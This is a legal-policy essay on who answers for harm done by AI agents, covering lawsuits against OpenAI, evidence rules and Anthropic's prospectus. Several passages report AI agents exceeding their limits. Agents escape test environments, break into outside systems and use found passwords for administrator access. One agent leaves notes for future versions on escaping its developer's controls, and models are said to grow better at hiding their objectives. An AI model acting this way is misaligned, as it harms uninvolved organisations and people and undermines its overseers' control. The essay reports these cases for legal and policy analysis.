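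Correspondents have a better claim against the practice than against the vendor. Patients gave their records to the practice, which had a duty to protect them. If the records leak in the EU, patients can seek compensation under data protection law, even for distress, if the practice broke the rules. The main US health privacy law gives patients no right to sue, so they depend on state law. California law allows each patient $1,000 for a negligent release, without proof of actual loss. Such a release affecting 2,000 patients could cost the practice $2 million, while it might recover no more than a year's fees from its vendor.

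Website owners also complain that agents ignore their rules. Anthropic makes Cowork users responsible for respecting other sites' terms, including limits on automated access. But a user who asks for the cheapest gloves doesn't know which sites Claude will visit, so she can hardly check their terms first. A site owner can pursue the vendor instead of the user, as Amazon did in November 2025 when it sued Perplexity over the Comet browser's shopping on Amazon's site.

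Some of the 2026 victims had no connection to any user. Agents at AI companies got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, citing Reuters, mentions break-ins by OpenAI's agents at an AI startup and an Australian health data portal, and several security incidents involving Claude. A vendor testing its own agent is also the deployer, so there is no customer for a responsibility clause to pass the loss to.

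The organisations could sue the vendor for negligently failing to contain its agent. They would probably have good evidence of that failure, but if they lost only money and staff time, they would face the same rule limiting claims for pure economic loss as the receptionist. The US computer-crime statute lets hacking victims sue for losses of at least $5,000, but it covers intentional access, and a vendor can argue that nobody intended the access. Product-liability claims by bystanders mostly require an injury or damaged property. The people whose health data was in the portal are even further removed from the vendor, and may not know which company's agent was involved.

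Regulators may be less willing to accept that nobody intended the breach. Free Press Journal reports that in September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result she couldn't have foreseen. The vendors' terms already make her responsible for it. The breached organisations never accepted those terms, but they also had no subscriptions to cancel, so customer pressure on vendors does little for them.

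## When a disclosure is used against the company that made it

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published an account of the incident. By 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts had quoted that account in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They listed the evidence OpenAI had to preserve and used the company's own phrases to describe several items, including every evaluation that prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". They also demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show they were under control.

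OpenAI could hardly have kept this incident quiet, since Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the FBI. But vendors choose how much to write in most support pages and system cards, and their lawyers know that a plaintiff may read these documents.

### What a disclosure can prove

A warning shows that the company that wrote it knew of the danger. In a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove that the company could have foreseen the harm. When the receptionist lost her savings, the vendor's documentation already described that kind of attack. The documentation is the vendor's best defense against the claim that it failed to warn her, but it also makes it very hard for the vendor to argue that nobody could have foreseen the theft.

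Knowledge matters even more for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. A California plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that the fixes were cheap. Ford had kept the test results to itself. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A public warning is weaker evidence of malice than an internal memo with the same content, because a vendor that publishes a danger can say it hid nothing.

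A disclosure can also show that the vendor knew of a safer design. Anthropic tells developers to get a person's approval for each action in a batch. If a vendor gave that advice but its own app asked only once per batch, a plaintiff could cite the documentation for her safer alternative design. She could also use a system card that reports attack rates with and without safeguards to estimate how much a missing safeguard would have helped.

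### What the evidence rules let in

Courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements that someone offers to prove that what was said is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied, make an exception for a party's own statements when the other side offers them. The receptionist can therefore use a vendor's support page to prove that prompt injection is a real danger. The vendor can show the jury the same page to prove that it gave a warning, but it will normally have to call a witness to prove that its safeguards work.

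Under Rule 407, if a company takes a step after an accident and that step would have made the accident less likely, a plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might put off repairs until a lawsuit was over. A plaintiff can still use the step for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

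Suppose a Windows agent had leaked someone's personal folders on 20 November 2025. Microsoft documented separate folder permissions for each agent on 5 December. In federal court, the victim couldn't cite those permissions as proof that the November design was defective, but she could cite them to rebut a claim by Microsoft that such permissions were impractical. Someone whose folders leaked in January could cite them for either purpose, because Microsoft made the change before that leak.

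The rule treats new warnings the same way. It protects a warning that the vendor publishes the day after an accident but not one published the day before, even though the earlier warning might have helped the user.

Incident reports get less protection than repairs. Several federal appeals courts have held that a company's investigation of an accident is not a remedial measure, so a plaintiff may be able to use OpenAI's account of what went wrong even if she can't use the fixes that followed. California's rule against using later fixes as evidence is narrower than the federal rule, because the state's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims. This matters because plaintiffs have brought many of the suits against OpenAI in California's state courts.

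### What the complaints quote

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI spent almost ten years warning the public that AI could be used for cyberattacks. It uses those warnings to argue that OpenAI knew of the risk and that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight.

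The state also cites OpenAI's private admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of those incidents and of answering subpoenas partly with "self-serving blog posts". According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company replied that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it. This reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it doesn't help show that the danger was unforeseeable.

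Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman described how superhuman AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. The state presents this as evidence that he recognised the danger of his own project. The post is weak evidence about ChatGPT because Altman wrote it seven years before the product existed and was describing a far more powerful kind of machine.

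Allegations about internal warnings are more damaging. Florida alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a one-week safety evaluation and that staff later called the process "squeezed" (Fox Business, *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). Seven private suits from November 2025 allege that OpenAI released the same model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). A nonprofit's suit over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The 15 attorneys general who wrote that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks" also used examples from inside the company, which Reuters had reported. In one, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's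 controls.

The best guidance from a court so far comes from *Garcia*, a Florida suit brought by a boy's mother over a Character.AI chatbot. She alleged that Google's researchers had raised concerns about such chatbots before two of its engineers left to found Character.AI. The judge let her pursue the claim that Google had knowingly helped put a dangerous product on the market. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling shows only that internal warnings can allow a case to proceed.

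Character.AI had also displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, but according to the complaint, some characters insisted they were real people. The judge let a consumer-protection claim go ahead too, so the reminder didn't end the case at the outset.

### Why fine print doesn't cure a headline

Consumer-protection law compares what a company told buyers with what was true. Under a 1983 policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

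Whether a claim is deceptive depends on the overall impression it gives. The FTC reasons that many people read only the headline, so accurate text further down may not correct a misleading one. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies mailed cheques for about $3.50, and anyone who cashed one signed up for a paid internet service. A federal appeals court found the mailing deceptive even though the back of the cheque disclosed this. A company may also break the law by attracting a customer with a misleading claim, even if she learns the truth before she pays.

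Florida's complaint shows how a state might apply this to AI. OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and the state alleges that they "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong". OpenAI can point to the notice beside the chat box that says ChatGPT can make mistakes, but people see it only once they are using the product. A better defence is that the law tolerates puffery, vague praise that no reasonable person takes literally. That defence is weaker for a promise of constant oversight during testing, which is specific enough to be false. However, a regulator would still have to show that ordinary ChatGPT buyers cared how OpenAI tested its unreleased models.

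Florida also borrows from a separate test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The state alleges that people can't avoid ChatGPT's dangers because OpenAI makes no effort to disclose them. A clear warning would weaken that argument if users could follow it.

Similarly, under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, accurate information can count as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer.

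### Agents for sensitive work

Some vendors sell AI for medical, legal or financial work while their help pages advise against giving an agent sensitive data. The sales offers and the warnings often concern different products, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Anthropic offers Claude for Healthcare to hospitals and insurers, with arrangements designed for US health-privacy law. Its advice against processing medical information is about the feature that lets Claude click around a user's screen in Cowork. A lawyer who quoted that advice against the healthcare product would be comparing products with different safeguards.

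The receptionist's employer might not know that. A dentist who saw the healthcare advertising and then bought an ordinary Pro plan could believe she was getting the same protection. Whether Anthropic had misled her would depend on how clearly the advertising said which product it meant. The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of its target audience, and a small practice has less expertise than a hospital's purchasing department.

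The case against a company is stronger when its promise and its warning concern the same product. For example, Anthropic promises that Claude keeps working while the user steps away, and on the same page asks users to monitor that work. Anthropic could answer that people can step away and still check in from time to time. But a reader who saw only the promise would expect to do much less monitoring than Anthropic recommends.

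OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 is harder to classify. Florida quotes the launch post, in which OpenAI promised that users could update spreadsheets with new financial data and "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries". OpenAI also discussed prompt injection in the post, and on the same day Altman wrote publicly that he wouldn't yet use the agent for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information. His remark was more candid than most support pages, but someone who saw only an advertisement would have missed it. The remark helps OpenAI show that it was open about the risk, and it also helps a plaintiff show that the company was selling an agent for tasks its own chief executive wouldn't trust it with.

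### The states and the FTC

The Hugging Face letter led to formal action within weeks. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's deceptive trade practices law. On 14 October, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. Most of the alleged harms come from what was said in conversations, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

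Agents are a smaller part of these suits, but the states cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face as evidence that agents can commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tests agents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

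At the announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. In its petition, her office accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Altman's remark was hardly a usable warning, since it did not tell parents which bad things to expect.

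The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that agents don't "break loose" on their own. If the FTC follows his view, a vendor that calls its agent unpredictable, perhaps hoping to excuse what the agent does, would be giving the agency evidence that it released something it knew it couldn't control.

In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC can use these documents to compare what each company knew with what it told customers. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). These are steps in an investigation, and the FTC has not found that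 either company deceived anyone.

Even a successful case might do little for someone who has already lost money. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' losses. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, but civil penalties go to the state. The receptionist could sue under her own state's consumer law, since such laws often cover purely financial harm. But Florida courts generally award only the difference between a product's promised value and its actual value. Under that rule, she might recover just the price of a $20 subscription after losing $20,000.

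### Whether vendors will write less

A vendor's lawyer has reason to prefer vague warnings. "Agents can make mistakes" gives a plaintiff almost nothing to quote, while an example of a malicious email that makes an agent transfer $1,000 proves foreseeability. Anthropic has told investors that its risk statements may be used against it in litigation. OpenAI dropped the example of prompt injection from its help page when the cloud browser replaced the older agent. A lawyer worried about liability would want that change, but an editor could also have made it to shorten the page.

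But vague wording makes a failure-to-warn claim easier to win. Suppose a vendor with a vague disclosure faces ten lawsuits and loses four. With a specific disclosure, it loses more design claims but fewer warning claims, and so loses three of the ten. The specific disclosure therefore reduces the vendor's losses unless admitting the risk attracts more lawsuits. If it attracts five more and the vendor still loses 30% of its cases, it can expect to lose 4.5 instead of four. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

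Leaving a weakness out of a system card also doesn't hide it for long once a lawsuit begins. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs can ask for the original test results. If the vendor knew of a 20% failure rate and published only reassurance, the plaintiff can argue that the vendor both knew about the problem and concealed it. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the firm representing Kentucky in its chatbot suit played a lead role in the opioid and social media litigation. The firm therefore has plenty of experience finding such documents.

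The worse danger is that vendors will avoid running tests, or avoid writing down the results. The law discourages this to some extent, because under the 1998 Restatement a seller is responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. But without recorded results, a plaintiff has to reconstruct what those tests would have found, which is much harder than quoting a system card.

### Protecting candid disclosures

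In the late 1990s, companies similarly feared that plaintiffs would quote their warnings about software that might fail in the year 2000. Congress passed a law in 1998 that generally stopped litigants from using a company's "readiness disclosure" to prove that the statements in it were true, with exceptions for bad faith and fraud. Legislators could give system cards the same protection.

Hospitals and pilots have narrower protections. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to specialist safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally can't obtain those analyses. The lawyers can still get the medical records, so the law protects the hospital's candid discussion without hiding what happened. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the aviation regulator may still record the violation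 if it finds out another way.

Judges have been less willing to create such protections themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to shield a cruise company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have enough other reasons to carry them out, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. That argument is more convincing for internal tests than for publishing the results, because a vendor can learn what it needs from a test without telling its customers.

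Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a much broader protection for AI in June 2025. Her RISE Act would have shielded developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their models, provided the developers published model cards and specifications. It would not have covered recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill required developers to update the documents as they discovered new failures, but not to fix those failures. A vendor could have disclosed a weakness, left it unfixed, and been safer from lawsuits than a competitor that fixed the same weakness without disclosing it.

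Immunity would also weaken the incentive to pay for repairs. In the earlier example, the $30 safeguard was worth building only if the vendor bore at least 37.5% of users' losses. If publishing a card reduced the vendor's share to zero, the fear of losing customers would be its only reason to build the safeguard.

A rule that merely kept the warning out of evidence would do less damage, because plaintiffs could still sue and prove the defect in other ways. But it would have to apply to both sides. If the vendor could show the jury its warning to prove that the receptionist knew the risk, but she couldn't use it to prove that the vendor knew, the rule would help only the vendor. A fairer version would let her quote the warning once the vendor relied on it.

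Legislators could also make the protection expire unless the vendor repairs the weakness within, say, 90 days. Security researchers often give software companies about that long to fix a flaw before publishing it. A deadline works for bugs that can be patched, but OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to fully solve prompt injection, so the law would have to accept partial measures, such as blocking payments to strangers. A judge would then have to decide whether the vendor had done enough, using much the same evidence about safer designs that the protection was meant to keep out of court.

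## What risk factors in securities filings do

A vendor's lawyer may want a support page to include as little as possible about what an agent can do wrong, but will usually want to list every danger in a document for investors. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out, and each extra warning makes such a suit harder to win.

### Why companies warn investors

Item 105, the SEC's rule on risk factors, covers only material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The SEC discourages generic risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them must put them at the end of the list. If the list runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Since 2005 the SEC has required risk factors in annual reports as well as in offering documents.

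The strongest pressure to disclose risks comes from section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement. Section 11 lets people who bought those shares sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the SEC's rules required. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, and buyers usually don't have to show that they read the document.

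Suppose a vendor sells 100 million shares at $80 without mentioning that its agent has emptied several customers' bank accounts. When the news comes out, the price falls to $60. The buyers can claim up to $20 a share, or $2 billion, minus any part of the fall the vendor proves had another cause. A customer whose account the agent emptied might recover $240 under the vendor's terms of service.

Investors who sue over later statements, such as annual reports, mostly have to use the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which is harder on them because they must prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court also held that they can sue over an omission under the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

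Companies also list risks to protect their forecasts. Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't win a private suit over a forecast if the company identified it as one and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. For example, a publicly traded vendor might predict that its agent will do a small firm's bookkeeping unsupervised by next year, and warn that prompt injection could prevent this. If the forecast proves wrong, the warning protects the vendor. Even without a warning, the investors would have to prove that the vendor knew its forecast was false.

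Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour, so a company selling shares to the public for the first time has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993) concerned bonds that financed the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus given to investors predicted that the casino would earn enough to repay the bonds. It also warned in detail that the casino was unfinished, had no operating history and might not earn enough. A federal appeals court ruled for the casino's backers because no reasonable investor could have read those warnings and still treated the prediction as reliable.

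The court added that a vague or standard warning wouldn't have been enough. The doctrine also doesn't protect a company that already knows the bad news. A New York judge compared such a company to a hiker who warns a companion about a ditch, knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

### When the risk has already happened

In March 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that privacy failures could damage its business, and in its next two quarterly reports it said its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court let investors sue, reasoning that warning that something could happen may mislead people if it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

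The same court went further in *In re Facebook Securities Litigation* (2023). Facebook had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its reputation, although it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that its business had not yet suffered when it wrote the warning. The court held that the warning could still be misleading, because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard arguments in the case in November 2024 but dismissed it later that month without deciding it.

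The ruling therefore stands in the western states, including California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Courts elsewhere may disagree. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), another appeals court said that risk factors concern possible future harms and aren't meant to inform investors of current problems.

The SEC enforces a similar principle. In 2024 it fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when Unisys knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of its data.

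The rule against presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened probably does more to make companies that sell agents candid than Item 105 does. "Our agents could gain access to other companies' systems" is an adequate warning until an agent does it, and then a careful lawyer will want to add that it has happened. Support pages have no equivalent rule. A vendor can keep telling users that an agent "may make mistakes" however many it has made, unless the wording becomes misleading enough to break consumer-protection law.

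### Whether investors learn anything

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested whether risk factors are all boilerplate. It used keyword lists to sort the text of annual reports into five kinds of risk, such as financial and legal. Companies that faced more risk wrote more, and they gave more space to the kinds they were most exposed to. The text was also related to how risky investors judged the shares to be and how much they would pay for them.

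Riskier companies would have riskier shares whatever they wrote, so a study of changes in each company's disclosures is more convincing than a comparison between companies. *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) counted the sentences about risk in annual reports from 1994 to 2007 and compared each report with the previous year's. When a company added such sentences, its share price became more volatile and trading in its shares increased. The relationship was weaker for changes that set a company apart from others in its industry, which gives some support to the criticism that risk disclosures are boilerplate.

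Specific risk factors seem to be more informative than general ones. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured specificity by using software to count names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money, then dividing the total by the number of words. "Our agents may delete customers' data" would score zero, while "In July 2026 one of our agents deleted a database in Ohio, and we paid $2 million" would score higher because it contains a date, a place and a sum. The market reacted more strongly to annual reports with higher scores, and analysts were better at judging those companies' risks.

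Investors can miss useful information in public filings. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Shares in companies that changed their wording went on to do worse than shares in companies that repeated it, by as much as 1.88 percentage points a month, and changes to risk factors were especially informative. Share prices hardly reacted when the reports came out, so most investors apparently hadn't compared them. Investors may miss fewer changes now that an AI model can compare two filings in seconds.

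A company that expects lawsuits has another reason to write at length. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) reports that judges and SEC staff were less likely to consider longer and more standardised disclosures inadequate. The judges were applying the 1995 safe harbour, which is supposed to reward "meaningful" warnings. If Cazier and colleagues are right, a lawyer who pads the list serves the client well, even though Hope and colleagues' results suggest that investors would prefer more specific disclosures.

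Warnings about AI have spread quickly in securities filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies and found that the share mentioning an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many companies wrote in general terms or didn't explain what they were doing about the risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023, and that reputational damage was the most common concern.

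Most of these companies use AI made by others. The few listed companies that sell agents have more to disclose, but until recently the largest of them, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, earned most of their money from other products and services.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October, gave investors their first long account of the risks of a company that sells little besides AI. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, which would take most people nearly five hours to read, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX, which also develops AI and went public in June, had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than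 250.

The length of the risk factors is weak evidence of candour. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, wrote 50,400 words of them, even though its computers are not expected to pose an AI agent's risks, such as deleting a dental practice's inbox. Much of the difference in length from Meta's may reflect changes in lawyers' habits. Some of Anthropic's 93 pages cover the usual subjects, such as keeping staff and paying for computing power.

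The passages on agents are more useful. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes a version of the prospectus in which Anthropic said that its agents keep deep access to customers' systems and can work alone for days. Free Press Journal reports from the same version that the agents could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic added that the law on such accidents is unsettled, and that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) discusses this warning alongside a suit over attacks by OpenAI's agents, which may soon lead courts to start settling the law.

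Anthropic also described risks from using its models inside the company, where they write much of its code and do a growing part of its safety research. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or weaken future models. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline". It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A dentist deciding whether to give Claude access to her inbox would probably want to know at least that Anthropic may become less able to measure its models' alignment.

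In one place, Anthropic went beyond hypothetical risks and disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one incident, in which a model found a password and used it to get administrator access. The model then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

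The public already knew part of this. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported on 3 August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of containment and hacked other companies. Anthropic might have told investors about the incidents without legal pressure, since it often publishes unflattering results. But after the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, a California company that knew of these break-ins and warned only that they could happen would have risked a lawsuit.

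Within a week, in an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the definition is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and that meeting it could trigger extra safety rules. The amendment also contained Anthropic's first full third-quarter results, which most investors would have looked at first. Finding the new sentence meant comparing two very long documents or reading someone who had, the kind of work that Cohen and colleagues found investors neglecting.

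### Candid by whose standard

Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings and describes the filing as "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, disagrees, objecting that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

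Mills and Mowshowitz are using different standards. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies going public, few of which have had to mention human extinction. Mowshowitz compares the filing with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The passages that reporters quoted from the filing warn that advanced AI can "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Those passages give no probability, so an investor could agree with them and still believe the chance is one in a million.

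Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on extinction, but the point matters less for a prospectus than it seems to. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also wipe out the investor's other shares, so the risk of one gives her no reason to prefer those shares to Anthropic's. She should care more about risks that would hurt Anthropic in particular, such as a large court judgment that its insurers won't pay. The filing is fairly specific about those risks.

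These risk disclosures did not deter buyers. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares ended their first day at just over $97. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that this was 17% above the offer price, which implies an offer price of about $83, above the range in the amendment.

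Investors might have paid even more without the risk factors, so this doesn't prove that they ignored them. Anthropic had also been giving similar warnings for years, and information investors already have shouldn't move a price. Ortutay suggests another possibility, that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. When a company warns that its product might be too powerful to control, it also tells investors that the product is powerful.

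OpenAI's investors had less information. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed privately. SEC rules allow this, and staff can comment on a draft before outsiders see it. A company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Until OpenAI publishes its filing, outsiders can't compare its risk factors with Anthropic's or with OpenAI's own support pages.

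### What Anthropic tells users about the same risks

The table below compares how Anthropic describes the same accident to users and to investors. The left column comes from the Cowork support page and the consumer terms, and the right column comes from the prospectus as Free Press Journal describes it.

| Subject | What Anthropic tells users | What Anthropic tells investors |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that are hard to undo | Keep backups, and approve permanent deletions | Agents could delete data or make payments that are difficult to reverse |
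| Who answers for the agent | The user, for everything Claude does on their behalf | Customers and users may bring large, unpredictable claims against Anthropic |
| Whether an agent's act binds the user | The user is responsible for purchases and messages | Unsettled |
| The most Anthropic pays | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | The caps may not be enforceable or adequate |

A company's contracts and its risk factors don't strictly contradict each other. The company sets out the terms it wants in a contract and admits in a risk factor that a judge may refuse to enforce them. A reader who understands the usual phrase "to the extent permitted by law" can reconcile the two.

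The receptionist probably doesn't read securities filings. If Cowork deletes two years of the practice's records and she looks up who is responsible, the support page says without qualification that she is. She may reasonably conclude that there is no point in calling a lawyer. An investor reading the filing would learn that Anthropic isn't sure it could avoid paying for the same accident. The doubts that might encourage her to make a claim therefore appear in a document for people deciding whether to buy shares.

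She could ask her lawyer to use the prospectus. Like a support page, it is generally admissible against the company that wrote it, and it would help show that Anthropic foresaw agents deleting data. It would help much less against the liability cap, because a judge decides as a question of law whether a cap is enforceable, and a company can warn that a court might strike out its clause without conceding that the clause is unenforceable.

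Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). This warning protects Anthropic against its shareholders. If a jury awards a large sum because of an old blog post, shareholders will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned. The warning can't stop a customer from quoting the company's statements in a lawsuit.

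Anthropic's prospectus and its support page describe risk differently because of who can sue if the description is bad. If Anthropic had left a serious risk out of the prospectus and the share price had fallen as a result, the buyers of those 825 million shares could have claimed up to $825 million for every dollar of the fall. If it leaves the same risk off a support page, an injured user may have a failure-to-warn claim, but a user who loses only money probably has no claim under product law and a contract claim worth $120.

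Anthropic could easily narrow the gap by adding a sentence to its support page saying that the law on agents is unsettled and that users may have rights the page doesn't describe. Its lawyers might object that this would encourage claims. The FTC, which has demanded both companies' marketing and safety documents, may also be interested in why investors got that warning but users didn't.

### Harms that shareholders don't pay for

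Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, makes the broader criticism that Anthropic's prospectus treats rogue agents, lost jobs and concentrated power as financial risks to the company. He wants an account of how the company's products might harm everyone else.

This description of the filing is accurate, and it would fit any filing that followed Item 105, which requires companies to disclose what makes the investment risky. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that the system is good because people learn the risks clearly before deciding whether to invest. That is a good defence of risk factors where investors are concerned, since they can decline to invest, but the person whose information Anthropic's model opened during a test had no such choice.

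Shareholders' interests overlap with the public's when a company that harms people gets sued, loses customers or attracts regulators, but many harms never come back to the company as costs. Suppose hijacked agents cost 1,000 people $20,000 each. For many of those people the loss would be a disaster. The total, $20 million, is about 0.1% of the $17 billion in revenue that Rijo reports for Anthropic's third quarter, so it would hardly matter to investors even if the company had to pay the full amount. If product law doesn't cover pure economic loss and the contracts cap the rest, the company won't have to pay even that. Risk factors therefore leave out harms that liability law doesn't make the company pay for.

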